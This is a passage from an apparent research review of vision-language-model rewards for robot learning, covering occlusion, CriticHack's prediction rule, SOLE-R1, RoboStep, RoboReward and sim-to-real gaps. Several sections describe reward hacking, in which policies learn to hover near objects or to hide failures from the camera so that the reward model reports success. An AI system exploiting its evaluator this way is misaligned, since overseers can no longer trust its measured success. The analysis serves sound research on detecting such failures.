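The paper also tests a learning program that accounts for what the person can observe and believe. In four small simulated cases, this program found the best policy three times, once by luck according to the paper, while the ordinary program never did. In the fourth case, two outcomes produced the same observation, so the feedback could not determine how much each was worth.

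A reward computed from images cannot account for what the images don't show. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) notes that this limit breaks the guarantee of potential-based shaping, which is that the added rewards don't change which policy is best. A model that has a memory or receives the whole execution can restore the guarantee, because its reward then depends on everything the images have shown so far.

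### Perceived and true success

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to fit a nut onto a peg, using a VLM's classification of success or failure as the only reward. Over five training runs, the predicted reward increased while true success stayed at zero. The VLM often classified the task as successful too early, for instance when the arm had only picked up the nut. These false positives don't show whether anything was hidden from the camera.

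As a remedy, Gumbsch and colleagues let a second VLM rewrite the task instruction, then test each version on a few demonstrations. An instruction's score is the share of failures the first VLM recognises when given that instruction, plus 0.01 times the share of successes it recognises. False successes therefore count far more than missed ones, which makes sense because a policy can learn to repeat a false success. But an instruction that always leads to the answer "failure" scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. To avoid such instructions, they repeat the search from different starting points and keep the best result.

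A better instruction can correct misread evidence. When a success and a failure look identical, this scoring rule favours rejecting both. The policy then cannot exploit the failure for reward, but it also gets no reward for succeeding.

#### SOLE-R1 as the only reward

Schroeder and colleagues studied both problems on a much larger scale. Their reward model, SOLE-R1, is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-VL with eight billion parameters. At each step, it receives the task sentence, the first frame, the most recent frames and its previous progress estimate. It writes a short explanation of what has changed and then estimates progress as a number between −100 and 100. The training program clips and scales this number to produce the reward.

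The robot part of SOLE-R1's training data consists of 1.2 million written explanations for 41,000 videos. To include failures, the researchers inserted random actions into simulated demonstrations and played parts of real videos backwards. The model first learned to imitate the explanations and progress numbers. Because the progress number is only a small part of each answer, a second stage used reinforcement learning to reward accurate numbers directly.

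They then trained policies on 40 tasks, in four groups of simulated environments and on a real robot arm. The policies started from random actions and learned only from the model's reward, without demonstrations or a success signal. With SOLE-R1, they reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks, compared with 7 for GPT-5 and 5 for Gemini. Robometer and other specialised models that don't write explanations had almost no success outside Meta-World. SOLE-R1 received two camera views, while GPT-5 and Gemini received only the external view, which had worked best for them in the earlier camera test.

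To find out why policies failed, Schroeder and colleagues compared *perceived success*, the highest progress the model predicted in an episode, with *true success*, the highest reward from the simulator's measure. Both are averaged over episodes. High perceived success with low true success indicates reward hacking. If both are low, the paper calls the failure signal-limited, meaning that the model's reward was too flat or noisy for the policy to learn from. Failures with rewards from GPT-5 and Gemini were mostly reward hacking, while those with rewards from SOLE-R1 were mostly signal-limited.

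#### How many errors came from incomplete views

The researchers also reviewed 100 rollouts by hand and gave each failure one main cause.

| Main cause | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Object's state ambiguous in an incomplete view | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Relied on the look of success, such as closeness | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
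| Reported a success that the images contradicted | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

Incomplete views were the main cause of 29% of SOLE-R1's failures and 11 to 15% of the other models'. These percentages are shares of each model's own failures, so they don't show that SOLE-R1 handles incomplete views worse. SOLE-R1 fell short of 50% success on 16 tasks and GPT-5 on 33. If the same shares applied to those tasks, incomplete views would explain about five of SOLE-R1's failed tasks and four of GPT-5's.

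Occlusion also contributes to errors counted in other rows of the table. Missed contacts were most common in situations such as the gripper blocking the wrist camera. Some false reports of success came from a model mistaking an occluded object for a lifted one. The 11% for GPT-5 therefore probably underestimates how often a poor view played some part.

An incomplete view can make the reward too low or too high, depending on how the model scores unclear cases. SOLE-R1 tends to give a low score when the view doesn't show whether an object is in the gripper. This makes it harder to exploit, but the policy may get no reward for a near miss that it needs to build on. A model that gives high scores in unclear cases rewards the policy for producing unclear views.

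Changing SOLE-R1's training shifted the balance between signal-limited failures and reward hacking. Without the written explanations, its scores were flatter and more failures were signal-limited. When its simulated training videos contained no actual failed attempts, reward hacking increased, and policies learned to hover near the object or to hide a failure from the camera. This happened even though the training data still included reversed videos, so reversed videos did not fully substitute for actual failures.

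### Predicting which failures will grow

*CriticHack* offers a way to predict which failures training will make more common. It starts from a standard result about training that maximises reward but penalises a policy for moving away from its starting behaviour. If $\pi_0(\tau)$ is the starting probability of an execution $\tau$ and $r(\tau)$ is its reward, the best policy under this penalty is

$$\pi_k(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{k\, r(\tau)} ,$$

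where a larger $k$ means a weaker penalty and stronger optimisation. For small $k$, a type of outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward is higher than the average of the executions it competes with. It doesn't have to score higher than a success.

In a hypothetical example, 20% of a policy's attempts are successes, 20% are failures that the camera doesn't clearly show, and 60% are plainly visible failures. With $k = 3$, the shares change as follows.

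| Outcome | Share before | Score | $e^{3 \times \text{score}}$ | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 20% | 0.9 | 14.9 | 55% |
| Hidden failure | 20% | 0.7 | 8.2 | 30% |
| Visible failure | 60% | 0.1 | 1.35 | 15% |

The average score before training is 0.38. Successes and hidden failures both score above it, so training makes both more common and visible failures less common. The usual checks would not reveal a problem, because the reward model ranks every success above every failure and the success rate nearly triples. But the model's average error, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0, rises from 0.22 to 0.28. The model hasn't changed, but it now scores more of the cases that it gets wrong.

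Stronger optimisation eventually helps in this example, because successes still score higher than hidden failures. At $k = 10$, the shares are about 88% successes and 12% hidden failures. But if the evidence is missing altogether, a hidden failure looks the same as a success and also scores 0.9. Each then has a 44% share at $k = 3$, which approaches 50% as $k$ increases. If hidden failures start out twice as common as successes, they stay twice as common however large $k$ becomes.

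#### The stacking and drawer tests

*CriticHack* tested the rule with Robometer as the reward. A simulated robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so each wrong stack replaced a correct one. The rule therefore had to compare wrong stacks with correct stacks rather than with all executions.

The researchers tested three arrangements of the cubes. Robometer tended to score stacks higher when they used the cube in the second position, whichever cube that was. Before training, the researchers predicted that wrong stacks would increase only in the arrangement with the target first and a similar red decoy second, where Robometer's scores averaged 0.67 for wrong stacks and 0.55 for correct ones. Training reduced wrong stacks from 18% to zero in each of the other two arrangements but raised them from 20% to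 69% in this one. When the policy in this arrangement trained on the simulator's own success signal instead, wrong stacks disappeared, so Robometer's scores must have caused the increase.

The drawer test resembles the invented example more closely. The robot had to open the middle drawer. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for executions that opened the upper drawer, and 0.32 for all executions together. Training raised success from 17% to 27% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 25%. The policies behaved similarly on a real arm, where success rose from 11% to 18% and wrong-drawer failures rose from 8% to 24%. Each real-arm figure comes from 120 trials.

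In these failures, the camera showed which cube or drawer the robot had moved, but Robometer misidentified it. The experiments therefore support the rule but do not show that occlusion produces bad policies. However, the rule depends only on how common each outcome is and how it scores, so a hidden failure with an above-average score should also become more common.

#### Checking for hidden failures before training

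The paper recommends applying the rule before training. Researchers run the starting policy, label the outcomes, and compare the average score of the suspicious failures with that of the executions they compete with. This took 120 to 512 executions, while one training run took 5,040. The prediction was right in all nine main studies, and the researchers made seven of the predictions before training.

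*CriticHack* suggests that people can label real-robot executions for this check by watching the videos. If they watch the same video that the reward model scored, they will also miss any failure hidden from that camera. To catch hidden failures, the labels have to come from the simulator's state, another camera or an inspection of the scene afterwards.

A starting policy may also not yet produce the failure that training later exploits. The formula only reweights existing executions, but training can create new behaviour, so the paper treats the formula as an approximation for retraining the whole policy. This matters more for policies like those of Schroeder and colleagues, which begin with random actions. An early check might contain no example of a hand deliberately blocking the camera, but repeating the check during training could catch such behaviour as it appears.

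### The missing comparison

No study appears to have trained policies under conditions that differ only in occlusion, so the evidence that hidden outcomes cause bad policies is indirect. *CriticHack* shows that a reward model's errors can cause specific failures, and Schroeder and colleagues show that incomplete views accompany some errors, but neither isolates the effect of hiding the outcome. The comparison of single camera directions in *MVR* comes close to doing so, though moving the camera also changes the angle and how familiar the picture is.

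*TeViR* (2025) compared training with different combinations of cameras on two Meta-World tasks, with three runs per combination. Its reward measures how closely the robot's images match a generated video of the task, so it isn't a VLM reward in the usual sense. A close-up of the object was not enough on its own, but leaving it out made training unstable, especially for closing a window, where details of the object matter. However, the policies also learned from camera images, and it's unclear from the paper whether cameras removed from the reward were also removed from the policy's input. If they were, the robot may have performed worse because its policy had fewer views.

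*RMTL* gets a smoother reward by averaging across six cameras, but a smoother reward doesn't necessarily train a better policy. The paper compares training with one view and with several, but both versions used a single sentence for the whole task and neither learned it, so the comparison can't show whether the extra views help.

Researchers could make the missing comparison in a simulator by adding an opaque panel only to the images given to the reward model. The policy would receive the exact state, so the panel could affect it only through the reward. In one group, the panel would hide the place where the task succeeds or fails. In a second, it would cover an equally large but irrelevant part of the image, to control for the panel's strange appearance. A third group would keep the panel where it was in the first but add a camera behind it, to test whether restoring the hidden view also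 restores learning.

The simulator should record the type of failure as well as the success rate. If the reward model assumes success when its view is blocked, the policy should fail more often behind the first panel while still receiving a high predicted reward. With a cautious model such as SOLE-R1, the policy might stop improving once the cube disappears from view. The success rate could be the same in both cases, but the first model needs to give less reward for what it cannot see, while the second needs a better view.

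## From simulated to real robots: RoboStep and other transfer tests

A reward or a policy that works in a simulator may stop working when a real camera supplies the pictures. Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, define the *sim-to-real gap* of a policy $\pi$ trained in simulation as

$$G(\pi) = \psi_s(\pi) - \psi_r(\pi),$$

where $\psi_s$ and $\psi_r$ are the same measure of performance, such as the success rate, in the simulator and in reality. They trace the gap to differences in what the robot observes, how it carries out its actions, how the world responds and what reward it receives. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, divide the observation part into incomplete perception, for instance through occlusion, and a mismatch in how the sensors represent the scene. Incomplete perception can leave the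 decisive evidence missing, while a mismatch can cause a model to misread evidence that is there.

The measure $\psi$ has to work equally well in simulation and on the real robot, so using a VLM's verdict is risky. Suppose a policy succeeds in 60% of simulated attempts and 50% of real ones, but a VLM reports 55% and 65% because it judges rendered images more strictly. The success rate actually drops by 10 points on the real robot, but the VLM's figures suggest that it rises by 10.

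### Four routes between simulator and robot

Researchers combine simulators, real robots and VLM rewards in four main ways, which differ in whether the reward model or the policy has to cope with new viewing conditions.

| Route | Pictures for the reward model | Input to the policy | Exposed to the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a policy in simulation on a VLM reward, then deploy it | Rendered | Simulated, then real | Policy |
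| Test a reward in simulation, then use it on a real robot | Rendered in the test, real in use | Real | Reward |
| Train a reward on real video, then use it in simulation | Real in training, rendered in use | Simulated | Reward |
| Rebuild a real scene in simulation, train a policy there and return | Rendered from the copy | The copy, then the real scene | Policy, but less so if the copy is good |

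On every route, several viewing conditions usually change together. A real camera has a different lens and a slightly different position, the textures and lighting also differ, and cables or people may block its view. Rebuilding the scene is meant to keep most of these conditions the same.

The usual protection for a policy is *domain randomization*, in which the simulator varies textures, lighting, object positions and camera settings during training so that the real scene looks like one more variation. Da and colleagues note that too much variation can destabilise training, so some methods increase it gradually.

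Randomization does not help if the reward is wrong in every variation. If a VLM rewards a gripper for hovering in front of a cube, the policy learns to hover, and if it transfers perfectly, it will hover in front of the real cube too. Its true success rate is zero both in simulation and on the real robot, so its sim-to-real gap is also zero.

### RoboStep: code for guidance, a VLM for confirmation

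*RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest recent comparison of VLM rewards in simulation, along with real-arm tests of policies trained in rebuilt scenes. Its method requires much less of the VLM than a progress reward does. Before training, the language model GPT-5.5 splits the task into steps and writes code that computes a reward for each step from positions and other simulator quantities. For peg insertion, the steps are reaching the peg, grasping it, aligning it with the hole and pushing it in. During the alignment step, the code gives three-quarters of the weight to alignment and a quarter to keeping hold of the peg.

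At any moment, only the code for the current step $z_t$ is active:

$$r_t = D_{z_t}(o_t, o_{t-1}) + b_{z_t} e_t + P_t .$$

$D_{z_t}$ rewards progress within the step and maintaining conditions such as a firm grasp, and $P_t$ contains safety terms that apply throughout. When the robot completes the step, $e_t$ is 1 for that moment, the robot receives a one-time bonus $b_{z_t}$, and the next step begins. The policy also receives the current step number as input.

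A second VLM, Qwen3.5-9B, acts as the gate between steps. It receives the task, a description of what the finished step should look like, the first frame of the episode, the current frame and sometimes a few recent ones. It must answer "success", "failure" or "unknown", and only "success" moves the robot on to the next step. The evaluators in RRM-Bench-1K had no "unknown" option. Here, an obscured view can delay the reward without producing a false one, provided the VLM answers "unknown" when it can't tell whether the step is finished.

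In the main simulated experiments, the program checks the simulator's state and queries the VLM only when the step appears complete, usually for two moments in a row.

#### The 75 tasks

Zhang and colleagues trained policies from scratch on 50 Meta-World tasks, 19 ManiSkill tasks and 6 tasks from SoftGym, a simulator of cloth, rope and water. Within each simulator, they changed the reward but kept the learning algorithm and its settings the same. The figures are success rates in per cent, except for SoftGym, which has its own normalised performance score.

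| Reward | Source of the reward | Meta-World | ManiSkill | SoftGym | All 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The simulators' own reward | State | 81.8 | 31.0 | 57.7 | 67.0 |
| RoboStep, rule as gate | State | 68.3 | 42.6 | 31.2 | 58.8 |
| RoboStep, VLM as gate | State and images | 53.5 | 40.3 | 38.3 | 49.0 |
| Bonus for each subtask | State | 16.5 | 0.8 | 7.3 | 11.8 |
| SOLE-R1 | Images | 16.3 | 1.6 | 6.7 | 11.8 |
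| True success only | State | 7.5 | 3.2 | 37.2 | 8.8 |
| RoboReward | Images | 9.1 | 5.9 | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| Robometer | Images | 5.5 | 1.1 | 6.1 | 4.4 |

The VLM gate outperformed the rule on deformable objects (31.5% against 27.0%) and fluids (51.9% against 39.5%). It is hard to write a rule that recognises a folded cloth from particle positions, so judging from an image may work better in such cases.

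### Whether rendering explains the low scores

RoboReward was trained only on real robot video, so its 8.1% could mean that it misinterprets rendered images. Because the policies received the simulator's state instead of images, rendering could have affected them only through the reward. But the comparison with RoboStep involves many differences besides the images.

The most important difference is access to the simulator's state. On a subset of 18 tasks, Zhang and colleagues trained policies on the same code-based rewards, but with all the steps active at once, no bonuses and no step number for the policy. These policies still averaged 40.2%, although no VLM read images during training. Adding the step structure and the step number raised this to 67.8%. Much of RoboStep's lead can therefore come from information that an image-based reward lacks.

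When success in development tests stayed below 50% on a task, RoboStep also gave GPT-5.5 information about the failed training and up to five rounds to repair the reward. The progress models were not adapted to individual tasks in any comparable way.

Some of the progress models also didn't score every step. RoboReward normally scores a whole episode once, after it ends, but here it scored a moving window of video every 10 steps, and the program repeated each score until the next one. SOLE-R1 scored every 64 steps, and the program filled in the values between. Zhang and colleagues found SOLE-R1 particularly sensitive to such settings, though the main comparison used the same settings for every task.

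Reading the images perfectly would not guarantee a high success rate. The "true success only" row shows what a flawless success detector would have achieved. It averaged 8.8%, because a policy that starts with random actions rarely succeeds by accident and so has little to learn from. A progress reward should do better because it guides the policy before it succeeds, but a low result could mean that the reward was too flat or too noisy to learn from, whatever the images looked like.

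The two versions of RoboStep provide the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Replacing the rule with the VLM lowered the average from 58.8% to 49.0%. This drop reflects every kind of misreading by the VLM, and unfamiliar graphics are only one possible cause.

The controlled test of rendering style described earlier would settle the question. If better graphics raised SOLE-R1's average from 12% to 30%, rendering would be a large part of the problem, but if the average stayed at 12%, the other differences would be better explanations.

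#### How well the gate reads simulated images

Zhang and colleagues also measured the gate's errors on two Meta-World tasks, using 200 moments when the current step was complete and 200 when it wasn't.

| Task | "Success" when complete | "Success" when incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep an object into a hole | 80.5% | 79.5% |
| Pull a lever | 92.0% | 83.0% |

On the sweeping task, the VLM's answer contained almost no information about whether the step was complete. Larger models were not reliably better. A 27-billion-parameter model from the same family wrongly accepted 89.5% of incomplete sweeping steps and 38.5% of incomplete lever steps.

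RoboStep can still work with such a gate because it checks the simulator's state before querying the VLM. If the program queries only when the step is probably complete, a VLM that nearly always answers "success" does little harm. Results were much worse without this check. When the program queried the VLM at fixed intervals, the success rate on ten Meta-World tasks was 12.7% with a query every 16 steps and 31.4% with one every 128. With the rule as the gate, policies reached a 92.2% success rate on the same ten tasks.

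Frequent questions are dangerous because a single wrong "success" moves the robot on to the next step. If the gate wrongly accepts an unfinished step 30% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false acceptance in five questions is $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83%. A wrong "failure" only causes a delay, since the program can ask again. In a test with artificial errors, a false-acceptance rate of 30% cut success from 94.0% to 21.8%, while a false-rejection rate of 30% cut it to 66.0%.

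The same VLM did much better when it could compare the scene with an earlier picture. In another experiment, the researchers moved the object or its target after a robot had completed a step, then let the VLM compare the current frame with one from before the disturbance. The VLM sent the robot back to an earlier step within ten moves in 199 of 200 episodes. The robot completed the task in 152 of them, compared with 153 when it had perfect information from the simulator. Visible shifts of 4 to 16 centimetres are probably easier to recognise than a step that is nearly finished, but the result suggests that the graphics alone didn't make the images unreadable.

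### RoboStep on a real arm

For the real-robot test, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt four tabletop scenes in simulation and trained a policy for each task there. They then ran the policies on a real UR3 arm, without real demonstrations or further training.

The scenes come from *RoboSnap* (2026), an earlier project by several of the same researchers. It turns a single colour photograph into a simulated scene with separate objects that can move and collide. Software can then edit the scene or render it from new viewpoints.

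To match the simulated scene to the real one, the team aligned the positions of the robot's base, the objects and the arm, and calibrated the external camera and the laptop's hinge. They relied on the reconstruction for the scene's appearance and didn't measure how closely its colours and lighting matched the real camera's images. They also avoided part of the problem by giving the policy features computed from the camera image. For the laptop, this was an estimate of how far the edge of the screen had moved, and they added 2 millimetres of noise to it during training.

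The researchers trained two versions of each policy, one with the current step number as an input and one without it. On the real robot, the VLM gate supplied the step number. They tested each version in 100 simulated episodes and 30 real trials per task, and reported success rates in per cent.

| Task | With step: simulated | With step: real | Without step: simulated | Without step: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
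| Close the laptop | 45.0 | 33.3 | 33.0 | 26.7 |
| Put the pen in the cup | 25.0 | 13.3 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Put the right-hand cube in the cup | 36.0 | 23.3 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| Put the Rubik's cube near the cup | 41.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 23.3 |
| Average | 36.8 | 25.0 | 25.3 | 16.7 |

The success criteria were physical, such as a laptop angle below 10° or a distance of at most 5 centimetres between cube and cup, so the comparison doesn't depend on VLM scores. With the step number, the policies' success rate fell by about 12 percentage points, or a third, from simulation to the real robot. Chance variation in the trials would not easily explain a drop this large, but the result is based on one selected policy per task.

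The benefit of the step number is less certain on real robots. Policies with it succeeded in 30 of 120 trials, and those without it succeeded in 20 of 120. The difference of 8.3 percentage points has a standard error of about 5 points, although the policies with the step number did better in all four tasks.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the sim-to-real drop to remaining errors in perception, calibration and physics, without separating them. Changing the policy's inputs can cause a large drop by itself. In a separate experiment on five simulated tasks, with the reward unchanged, success fell from 67.2% to 37.1% when the policy received image features and the robot's joint readings instead of exact object positions.

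The gate's accuracy on real images would help explain the drop, but the team reports error rates only for simulated ones. Its accuracy matters more here than in the main experiments because the real robot had no simulator state to filter the questions, so the program asked the VLM at regular intervals. A wrong answer could no longer distort training, but it could still give the policy the wrong step number.

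The two versions lost a similar share of their success on real robots (32% with the step number, 34% without it). If the gate had been far worse on real images, the version that depended on it should have lost more. With so few trials, this is weak evidence that the VLM handled the change to real images.

### RoboReward on real video and a real arm

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) give stronger real-robot evidence for using a VLM itself as the reward. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL to take video of a whole episode and score the result from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). They trained and tested the model on video of real robots, so it did not have to handle simulated graphics.

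Most public robot recordings show successes, so the researchers created failures from them. They paired videos with a different instruction, such as putting a pepper on a shelf when the robot had put it in a pot, and they cut successful videos short. Without these examples, the error of the four-billion-parameter model rose from 0.845 to 1.450 points.

The test set contains 2,831 episodes from 14 types of robot, with external and wrist cameras, and people checked every label. The eight-billion-parameter RoboReward had the lowest average error of 22 models, at 0.665 points on the five-point scale. GPT-5 mini followed with 0.691, and Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 had 0.906.

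Errors varied widely between the real datasets that these averages combine. GPT-5's error was 0.283 on one and 1.366 on another. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest error of any model on one dataset, 0.395, but its error on another was 1.491. RoboReward's error reached 1.394 on recordings of a two-armed robot. The datasets differ in robot, task, scene and camera at once, so the figures can't show which of these matters. But even without a shift from simulation to reality, a model that does well on one set of videos may do badly on another.

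Lee and colleagues then used the scores to train a real WidowX arm, starting from a policy that had learned from demonstrations. They compared RoboReward with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 and a person who judged each episode. The table shows the success rate over 20 trials.

| Reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
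| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

The improvement over the starting policy is large enough to be convincing despite the small number of trials. The remaining gap to the human judge is less clear for the drawer, where 80% and 90% are 16 and 18 successes out of 20.

The difference between these results and RoboReward's 8.1% in RoboStep's simulators can't be attributed to graphics alone, because the experiments differed in other ways. The WidowX policy could already do the tasks occasionally, while the simulated policies were trained from scratch. The real-robot experiment also used RoboReward as intended, with one score at the end of each episode. Finally, the real scene may have resembled RoboReward's training videos. Most of those videos came from a collection that includes recordings from the Bridge dataset, and the starting policy's demonstrations came from a later version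 of that dataset.

Lee and colleagues also trained policies in Robomimic, a simulator of arm tasks, with rewards of different accuracy. The correlation between a reward's accuracy and the policy's final success rate was 0.83, which supports testing a reward on recorded episodes before using it. But they had fine-tuned these reward models on Robomimic's own videos, so the experiment didn't test whether the models transfer between real and simulated images.

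### SOLE-R1 on a Franka arm

Schroeder and colleagues took the second route, testing SOLE-R1 in simulation and then using it to train a real robot. A Franka arm learned each of six tasks in the real world, starting with random movements rather than a policy trained in simulation. The tasks were picking up a can, pushing a can towards a cube, touching a strawberry among other objects, opening a drawer, closing a drawer and inserting a pipe into an opening.

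A camera behind the robot's shoulder and a wrist camera filmed each episode. The reward model received both views at 384 by 384 pixels, while the policy received them at 84 by 84. Barriers hid a second robot on the same table from the cameras. Each episode lasted 20 actions, one per second, and a person reset the scene afterwards. Training with SOLE-R1 stopped after two hours, which at the reported speed is about 3,000 actions, or 150 episodes.

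Several viewing conditions changed for the reward model SOLE-R1 on the real robot, including the angle of the wrist camera and the shape of the gripper's fingers. But SOLE-R1 had trained on both real recordings and simulated kitchens, so neither kind of image was entirely new to it. Its success on the real robot therefore doesn't show that a reward developed only in simulation would transfer.

The results are also hard to compare with the simulated ones. Each real task has one training run, normally followed by ten test episodes, and the success rates appear as bars without printed values. If a policy succeeds in five of ten episodes, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 19% to 81%, without accounting for variation between training runs. The success criteria are lenient too, since touching the strawberry or lifting the can at any point counts, even if the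 robot then drops the can.

SOLE-R1 was also faster, taking about one second to score a frame. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 took roughly eight or nine seconds, so they scored only half the frames, and some of their experiments still took up to five hours. A better result for SOLE-R1 on the real arm may therefore reflect more frequent rewards and an extra camera view, as well as better interpretation of real images.

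### Scoring the same execution in both worlds

All these projects report results from simulators and real robots, but not for the same executions. For example, AnyviewMeter's error was higher on a real arm than in simulation, but the tasks and the method of labelling progress also differed. To measure the effect of the images alone, a reward model has to score both a real execution and a simulated copy of it.

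The tools for rebuilding scenes make such a test practical. Researchers would record a robot at work, including its joint angles and the positions of the objects. They would then put the simulated copy into each recorded state and render it from the same camera position. Repeating the robot's actions in the simulator would be less reliable, because small errors in friction or weight would soon lead to a different result. In the notation of the first section, the comparison is

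$$\Delta = F\big(l, \psi(s, v_{\text{real}})\big) - F\big(l, \psi(s, v_{\text{copy}})\big).$$

If the two cameras match, $\Delta$ mostly measures the effect of appearance. Moving the virtual camera then shows the effect of viewpoint. Suppose a finished task scores 0.8 in the real picture, 0.7 in the copy and 0.4 in the copy from another angle. The change in appearance lowers the score by 0.1 and the new angle lowers it by another 0.3, so better graphics would recover only a small part of the loss. The recordings should include failures as well as successes.

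Restyling simulated frames as photographs changes their appearance with fewer resources, but it made no significant difference in Wang and colleagues' household test. Pose2CLIP also improved the images on which a reward was based, but it covers only a human body, not the objects around it.

Da and colleagues describe the opposite approach, which makes real observations resemble simulated ones so that a policy trained in simulation receives familiar input. A reward model could use the same approach. Restyling the simulator's frames makes more sense for a VLM that has learned mainly from photographs, but restyling the real frames may be better for a reward model fine-tuned in one simulator.

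Restyling can change the evidence in a frame. If a cup hangs a centimetre above the counter, a generator might close the gap and make a successful lift look like a failure, so people would have to check the restyled frames.

Reconstruction has a similar weakness. *RoboSnap* works from one photograph, which can't show the back of a box or the inside of a deep cup, so the software has to fill in the missing parts. These parts are mostly hidden from the original camera position but may be in the middle of the picture from a new one. A reward model could then lose accuracy because the copy is wrong there. Photographing the real scene from the second angle would show whether the viewpoint or the reconstruction caused the loss.
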